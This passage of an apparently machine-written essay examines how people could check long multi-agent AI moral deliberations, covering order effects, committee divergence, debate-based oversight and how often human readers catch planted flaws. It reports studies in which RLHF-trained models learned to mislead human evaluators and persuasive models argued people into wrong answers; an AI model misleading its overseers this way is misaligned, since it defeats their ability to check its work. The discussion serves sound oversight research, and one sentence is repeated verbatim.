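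GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models took turns. If Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately on nearly 90% of posts. The two agreed immediately on only 66% when they answered at the same time, and on about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. With all three models taking turns, they reached a consensus on almost every post, but the verdict could depend on which model started. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so verdicts on individual posts might change on a rerun. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large across 1,000 posts, however.

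When nearly all the agents in a record agree, many of them may have followed the first one to speak. Reviewers could check for this if each agent had to write down a verdict before reading anyone else's.

### Models from different developers

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 dilemmas to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Without extended reasoning, all the models gave the same verdict on 79. The other 21 included many that philosophers also dispute, such as whether to torture someone to find a bomb. Madur warns that the models had almost certainly seen the classic dilemmas in training, so they may have agreed on the easy ones by remembering the usual answer. Rewording had little effect, with each model giving matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of differently worded dilemmas.

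Differences between developers are easier to see when models have to act. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, Benedict Brady's test of 100 everyday scenarios, such as a sales executive who demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would break a moral duty, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that the other models refused. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour most when its instructions favoured either duties or outcomes. Three AI models from companies whose models were in the test scored the answers by majority vote, so the scores may reflect those models' views of ethics.

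Instructions that favoured duties also had a stronger effect than instructions that favoured outcomes. If the same is true of long deliberations, reviewers can't assume that assigning half the agents to each starting view will cancel the influence of those views.

### The same policy for different reasons

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes an experiment in which two panels of AI personas debated which patients should get ventilators when there are too few. Each panel had six members, four of whom were the same in both. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist in the first panel, and a legal adviser and a follower of Kant in the second.

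Both panels chose the same policy by four votes to two. Under this policy, doctors would rank patients by their chance of survival, settle ties with a lottery that slightly favoured health workers and people from deprived areas, and not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But three of the four members who sat on both panels changed their votes.

| Continuing member | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
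|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassess patients and move ventilators | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess patients and move ventilators | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Allocate once and never move ventilators |

On the first panel, some members worried about hidden bias in the survival scores, and the Catholic bioethicist thought removing a ventilator came too close to intentional killing. On the second, the legal adviser warned that moving ventilators might break the law. The warning persuaded the nurse, and the consequentialist also considered lawsuits, staff distress and lost public trust. *Simulating Ethics* (2025), the preprint behind the post, concludes that the new members changed the final positions of all four continuing members, although the disability-rights advocate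 voted the same way both times.

Someone who compared only the verdicts would think the second panel had successfully replicated the first, even though the two panels agreed for different reasons. If a court later ruled that doctors could legally move ventilators, the second panel's majority might disappear, while the first panel's would probably survive. Reviewers should therefore compare the reasons as well as the verdicts before they apply a conclusion to a new case.

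Each panel debated only once, so a second debate among the same members might have produced different votes. Still, other evidence suggests that models' stated reasons are less stable than their verdicts. When Madur turned on extended reasoning, the five models changed 1% to 9% of their verdicts, but changed the moral theory they cited in 9% to 19% of cases.

### Whether a longer deliberation would help

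Most of these tests used short dilemmas, and Tennant and colleagues' conversations lasted at most five turns. More reflection might remove the effects of procedure, but it might also increase them, because each early step shapes the later ones.

Some evidence suggests that reflection helps. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that when they repeatedly told models to correct their moral answers, performance stabilized after several rounds. However, two runs can settle on different answers. In Madur's study, extended reasoning raised the average number of model pairs that agreed on the 21 disputed dilemmas from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This increase could be chance, since Madur made many comparisons. Reasoning also produced a dissenter on four of the 79 dilemmas where the models had been unanimous.

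More reasoning can also make a model easier to influence. According to *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), GPT-4o gave in to nudges that appealed to moral authority about 10% of the time at baseline, 32% when it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, and 56% when it could reason at length. Newer models may behave differently.

The experiments closest to a real deliberation suggest that small differences can grow. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy questions for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness, so that exact reruns were identical, and reworded or reformatted each question in 19 ways that preserved its meaning. Committees given different versions of a question diverged as they talked and often reached different decisions. These small changes usually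 altered fewer decisions when the agents judged the question once, without discussion.

Shimao and colleagues also measured how fast identical runs on commercial AI services diverged. On one question, the average distance between committees' preferences grew by about 2% a round when all five agents used the same model, and by about 10% a round when they used different models. At 10%, the distance doubles in about seven rounds, but it can't grow indefinitely because preferences can only be so far apart. These rates therefore don't predict how a long deliberation would end. Letting agents see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested, but people probably wouldn't want moral reasoners to forget most of what they had heard.

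A tiny change to a model's computation can change an AI committee's decision, though not every such change does. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) made tiny changes to a model's internal activity at points where two next words were almost equally likely. They followed 15 of the resulting wording changes to the end of a committee's discussion. All 15 left lasting differences in the text, but only four affected a preference or decision, and three changed the final decision. The researchers chose these cases deliberately, so the results don't measure how often small changes alter decisions. Still, a record can pass an exact replay, which is good evidence that it is authentic, even though a slightly different start would have produced another verdict.

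Using many agents could help if they read the arguments in different orders. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 agents in the example favour whichever argument they read last, and everyone read the case for the critical-level view last. That view won by 6,100 to 3,900, but with the opposite order it would have lost by 4,100 to 5,900. If half the agents had read the arguments in each order, it would have won by 5,100 to 4,900. But varying the reading order wouldn't stop agents who then talk to one another from following whoever speaks first.

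### An experiment with longer and longer runs

To find out whether reflection reduces or amplifies these effects, researchers could vary the order of the arguments in deliberations of different lengths. They might choose 24 disputed moral questions and collect the main arguments on each. Groups of ten agents would deliberate for a total of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words. For each question at each length, ten groups would read the arguments in one order and ten in the reverse order. That makes 1,920 runs and about 5.3 billion words, roughly half the length of the example record.

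Researchers would keep the models, arguments, instructions and wording of the question the same. In a second set of runs, they would compare one agent working alone, ten agents writing at the same time and ten taking turns. Each run would total 1 million words, because otherwise a difference between one agent and ten could come from the ten writing more.

Running each order ten times also measures the effect of chance, which can determine the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a software task in which two runs with the same setup diverged at a single word, and only one completed the task.

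Suppose 70% of runs favour the critical-level view with one order and 40% with the other. Two runs with different orders then disagree 54% of the time, compared with an average of 45% for two runs with the same order. The difference in order adds only 9 percentage points of disagreement, because the added disagreement is the square of the gap between the two rates (0.3² = 0.09). Researchers should therefore report the gap of 30 points. Ten runs per order are too few to measure this gap well on one question, because the standard error would be about 21 points. Averaging over 24 questions reduces it to about 4.

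The experiment also needs to test whether the AI responds to good arguments. In some extra runs, researchers would add a strong new argument that panels of philosophers agreed should change the verdict. If the verdicts from long deliberations stayed the same both when the order changed and when the new argument was added, their stability would be no reason to trust them.

Graders who didn't know how a run was set up would score its final statement. They would record the verdict, any precise value such as the welfare threshold, and up to five main reasons from a list philosophers had drawn up in advance. They could compare two runs' reasons using the Jaccard index, which is the number of reasons the runs share divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each have five reasons and share three, the index is 3/7, or about 0.43.

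People don't give identical reasons either, so researchers need a human baseline. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases. Three leading models each matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of cases. People and models agreed less on which moral principles applied to everyday actions, with an average similarity index of 0.35. But the index was only 0.42 between people, so most of the difference in principles was not specific to AI. Between the leading models, it was 0.69.

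Two runs may also give similar reasons because the model tends to explain its answers in the same style, whatever the question. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models' explanations showed almost the same level of moral reasoning across six different dilemmas, while the level in people's explanations varied much more. Graders should therefore check that two runs on the same question share more reasons than two runs on different questions.

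A stated reason may not be what decided the verdict. Researchers could test this by restarting a copy of each finished run, telling it that one of its reasons was mistaken, and letting it reconsider. If two runs changed their verdicts after being told the same reasons were mistaken, that would be much stronger evidence that they relied on the same reasons than if both had only listed them.

If the gap between the two orders fell from 30 points at 10,000 words to almost nothing at 10 million, people would have good reason to think that longer reflection removes the effect of order. If the gap stayed the same or grew, they should treat the verdict in any single record as one sample from a range of possible verdicts. Either way, they would have to extrapolate to the example record, which is a thousand times longer than the longest runs.

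## Can people judge the passages they are shown?

A verdict can stay the same under every procedure and still rest on a bad argument. Random sampling and debate both end with a person reading a short passage and deciding whether it contains a flaw. Supporters of these methods expect that to be the easy part. Critics doubt it because the reader may need to know the rest of the record, and because the author may be so much more capable that the reader can't see what is wrong.

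Suppose a passage drawn from the example record argues that adding people with a welfare of 1 makes the world worse, because their lives fall below the threshold. This is correct if the threshold is 2. If the agents had settled two million passages earlier on a threshold of 0.5, it would be a serious mistake, but a reader couldn't tell from the passage alone. Another passage might include every definition the reader needs but defend a false step so skilfully that only a specialist in population ethics would notice.

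### Judging one step of an argument

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether a group of people could judge an argument if each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each estimated how likely a single step was to hold, and an argument passed only if every step did.

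The researchers analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges assessed the longer arguments, which averaged about four steps, one step at a time, the combined verdict was right 69% of the time at best, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. This rule accepted a step if nearly the lowest estimate for it was above 23%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

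Missing context caused many of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, so the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. Under one rule, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Because a missing premise is harder to notice than a bad one, a reader of a deliberation record would have the same trouble.

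Dividing an argument also creates more chances to reject it wrongly, just as extra rounds of checking do. Small checks work much better when each one contains everything the reader needs.

Small checks work much better when each one contains everything the reader needs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Instead of repeating the whole multiplication, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing this test, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing it five times. Few steps in a moral argument are so self-contained. Reviewers should therefore give readers the definitions and assumptions that a passage relies on, and let challengers explain an objection in their own words as well as quote the text.

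### Advice from one AI or two

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people argue about hard reading-comprehension questions before human judges who had not read the source text. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, where the adviser defended the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

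Part of this benefit came from the debaters' quotations, which gave the judges evidence they lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage weakens when judges can see the text themselves. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found smaller gains with AI judges on mathematics, programming and logic. Someone who reads one passage of a long record is more like a judge who can't see the text, so a challenger could help a great deal just by quoting the right earlier passages.

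Elasky and colleagues then tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

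| Debaters | Judge | Tasks the debater model solved alone | Tasks the judge solved alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
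| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges checked answers much less often once a critic was involved, and they treated the objection as one more opinion to summarise. The difference in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain these results, because it was about 9 percentage points for both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, but debate helped only the Qwen pair.

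Where debate helped, the main effect was that judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Reviewers of a deliberation record might therefore need only one good objection to each disputed passage, as long as they have to write down how they checked it.

All the judges in this experiment were AI models, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The tasks had answers that a computer could check, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to subjects without such answers. They also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given difference in strength between the overseer and the system it supervised, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

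### When a wrong answer comes with a good explanation

Advice can also make a reader's judgment worse. Si and colleagues (2024) gave 80 online workers either search results or a language model's explanations to help them fact-check claims. People who read the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people an argument for each side reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who had search results.

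Models can learn to exploit this tendency without being told to deceive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) examined models trained on human approval. The training did not make the models better at their tasks, but people who had only a few minutes to check the results became more likely to accept faulty computer programs and wrong answers about long texts.

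A 2025 experiment found a similar effect in live conversation. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders try to influence people taking a quiz. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for right answers, which raised quiz scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them.

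The participants in these studies were not specialists, and a professional philosopher might be harder to mislead about population ethics. But readers can't look up the answer afterwards as they could with a quiz question, so someone who accepts an eloquent but mistaken defence of the critical-level view may never find out that it was wrong.

As a precaution, readers could record their own verdict before they see anyone else's argument. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this kind of step, called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations alone did. Readers could also be shown only help that they can check, such as a link to an earlier passage rather than a polished restatement of the same argument. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that AI advice improves people's decisions only when it makes the recommendation easier to verify.

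### Experts without an answer key

Philosophers have settled few of their largest disputes, but they often agree about whether a particular argument is good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) build on this observation in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short texts that defend a position and critiques of each text, then had experts rate the critiques.

One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Bertie ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes that he ought to, and all of her beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Another critique objects that the second premise is the moral one, because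 it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

The experts didn't have to agree about the nature of morality to agree about these critiques. But context mattered. Cooper and colleagues note that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is reasonable against a general defence of utilitarianism, but nearly irrelevant if the author has limited the theory to finite cases. A reader who saw only the objection couldn't tell whether the theory was limited in this way.

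By August 2026 the collection contained 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100. Because experts differ, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. Researchers estimated this limit from about 50 critiques that four to six people had rated separately. Rating was slow, taking 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and critique. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and most of the other raters were co-authors, so the raters' agreement may partly reflect shared taste.

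In Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, well below the estimated maximum of about 91. Judging critiques makes up 60% of that index. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model that improved with training, but mostly at telling low-quality critiques apart. AI judges might therefore save time by removing the worst challenges to a record and leaving people to decide the closer cases.

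Experts agree less about plans than about arguments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 49% overall, but 68% in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

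Agreement rates don't directly measure accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability a. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 77% would mean each is right about 87% of the time, and 53% would mean about 62%. If they share a mistaken assumption, they could agree just as often while being right much less often.

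The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct mistakes like these. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Readers of a moral argument would probably have many disagreements of this last kind, which careful reading would not remove.

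AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice in 60% of the 92 pairs. The others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that excels at mathematics can make this kind of judgment in place of people.

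### Measuring how many flaws readers miss

If readers tend to miss flaws, finding none in a sample is weaker evidence that the record is sound, so reviewers need to measure how many flaws readers catch. One way is to plant known flaws in a copy of the record and count how many of them readers report. If readers find 140 of 200 planted flaws, their detection rate is about 70%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. Reviewers should calculate a separate rate for each kind of flaw, because the same reader might catch nine in ten arithmetic mistakes but only two in ten unfair descriptions of a rival theory.

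Planting many flaws can make readers unusually alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images for tools missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Reviewers should therefore plant flaws about as rarely as they expect to find real ones. At one flaw per hundred passages, a test with 200 flaws would require 20,000 passages, which would take about 1,300 hours to read.

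Reviewers can also compare two readers' lists of flaws to estimate how many flaws both readers missed, as they could with two groups' lists of missing considerations. Suppose one reader finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's 40, which suggests that the second reader's 30 are about half of all the flaws, so there are about 60 in total. Together the readers found 50, so they missed about 10.

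The estimated number of flaws is the two readers' totals multiplied together and divided by the number of flaws they both found, here 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. This assumes that a flaw the first reader finds is no easier for the second reader to find than any other flaw. If the text also contains 40 flaws that neither reader could recognise, the readers' lists will be the same, so the estimate will still be 60. The true number will be 100, and the readers will have missed 50.

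Even partial shared blind spots can cause this problem. Suppose half of 200 flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each reader finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

| Kind of flaw | True number | Found by each reader | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 65 |

The estimate is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. Together the readers found 115 different flaws, so they would think they had missed about 10, when they had missed 85. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes the two lists overlap more than they would by chance, as in Eckhardt and Lee's result about software.

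The estimate can also be too high if the two readers' lists barely overlap, as will happen when one looks for bad logic and the other for misquotations. False alarms have the same effect because two readers seldom imagine the same flaw. Reviewers should therefore confirm every report before counting it.

Using both methods together makes sense. If the two readers' lists give an estimate of 60 planted flaws in a text where reviewers planted 100, the reviewers know how far the two-reader estimate falls short for flaws of that kind. They could also pair readers who are unlikely to share blind spots, such as a supporter of the total view and a supporter of the critical-level view.

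### Requiring someone to explain the work

Scientific conferences could face a version of this problem if AI let people write papers on important questions without understanding them. A conference might respond by limiting how many papers each author can submit, publishing every submission with its authors' names, and requiring a video in which an author explains the work.

Rules like these would move some of the checking from reviewers to authors. Authors named on a public list would have a reason not to submit a paper they couldn't defend, and the video would make it harder to submit one that no author understood.

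People could ask for something similar before they accept a deliberation's conclusion. A named philosopher would explain each main argument without reading from the agents' text, then answer questions from philosophers who reject the conclusion. If nobody could explain why the threshold should be 2 instead of 0.5, people would have a good reason not to act on the conclusion.

However, a person can understand an argument and still be wrong about it, and a fluent video may persuade viewers in the same way as a fluent AI explanation. Answering live questions from opponents would be a harder test.

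### A trial with moral arguments

Researchers could test how well people judge moral passages by starting with 200 passages of 1,000 words, each from a different 20,000-word argument written by an AI. Half the passages would contain a serious flaw. Moral questions have no answer key, so a flaw would count only if philosophers who accept the argument's conclusion and philosophers who reject it both recognised the flaw after reading the whole argument. Both groups would also have to agree that the other 100 passages were sound.

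The readers would be people with no training in philosophy, philosophy graduates and professional philosophers. Researchers would show them the passages in four ways, and nobody would see the same passage twice.

| What readers see | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | How well simple random sampling works |
| The passage, the definitions it relies on and a traced summary | How much context helps |
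| The passage, one AI objection and a reply | How well people judge a debate |
| The whole argument, with the passage marked | How much people lose by not reading everything |

In the debates, the objection to a flawed passage would identify the real flaw. The objection to a sound passage would come from an AI system that was trying to win. Readers wouldn't know which kind of objection they were reading. Researchers would report how often readers rejected flawed passages and how often they rejected sound ones, because a reader could catch every flaw by rejecting every passage.

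If three readers from each group judged every passage in each of the four ways, the trial would need 7,200 judgments. At 12 minutes for a short text and 90 minutes for a whole argument, the judgments would take about 3,800 hours. Each detection rate would have a margin of error of roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on how much readers of the same passage agreed.

Readers would also state their views on each moral question in advance. If they noticed 80% of the flaws in arguments against their own view but only 50% of those in arguments for it, reviewers would need readers from both sides for every passage.

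If adding context raised the detection rate from 40% to nearly the rate when people read the whole argument, reviewers could still be shown short passages with that context included. If professional philosophers did much better than everyone else, they would have to do the judging, and other people would have to decide whether to trust them. If even the professionals missed most flaws after reading the whole argument, neither a larger sample nor a better challenger would help much.

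The arguments should come from at least three AI systems of increasing ability, with similar kinds of flaws in each system's passages. If readers did equally well against all three, there would be some reason to trust readers' judgment of a somewhat stronger system. If the detection rate fell from 80% for the weakest system to 65% and then 50% for the stronger ones, it should be expected to be lower still for agents that can do centuries of moral thinking in a few days.
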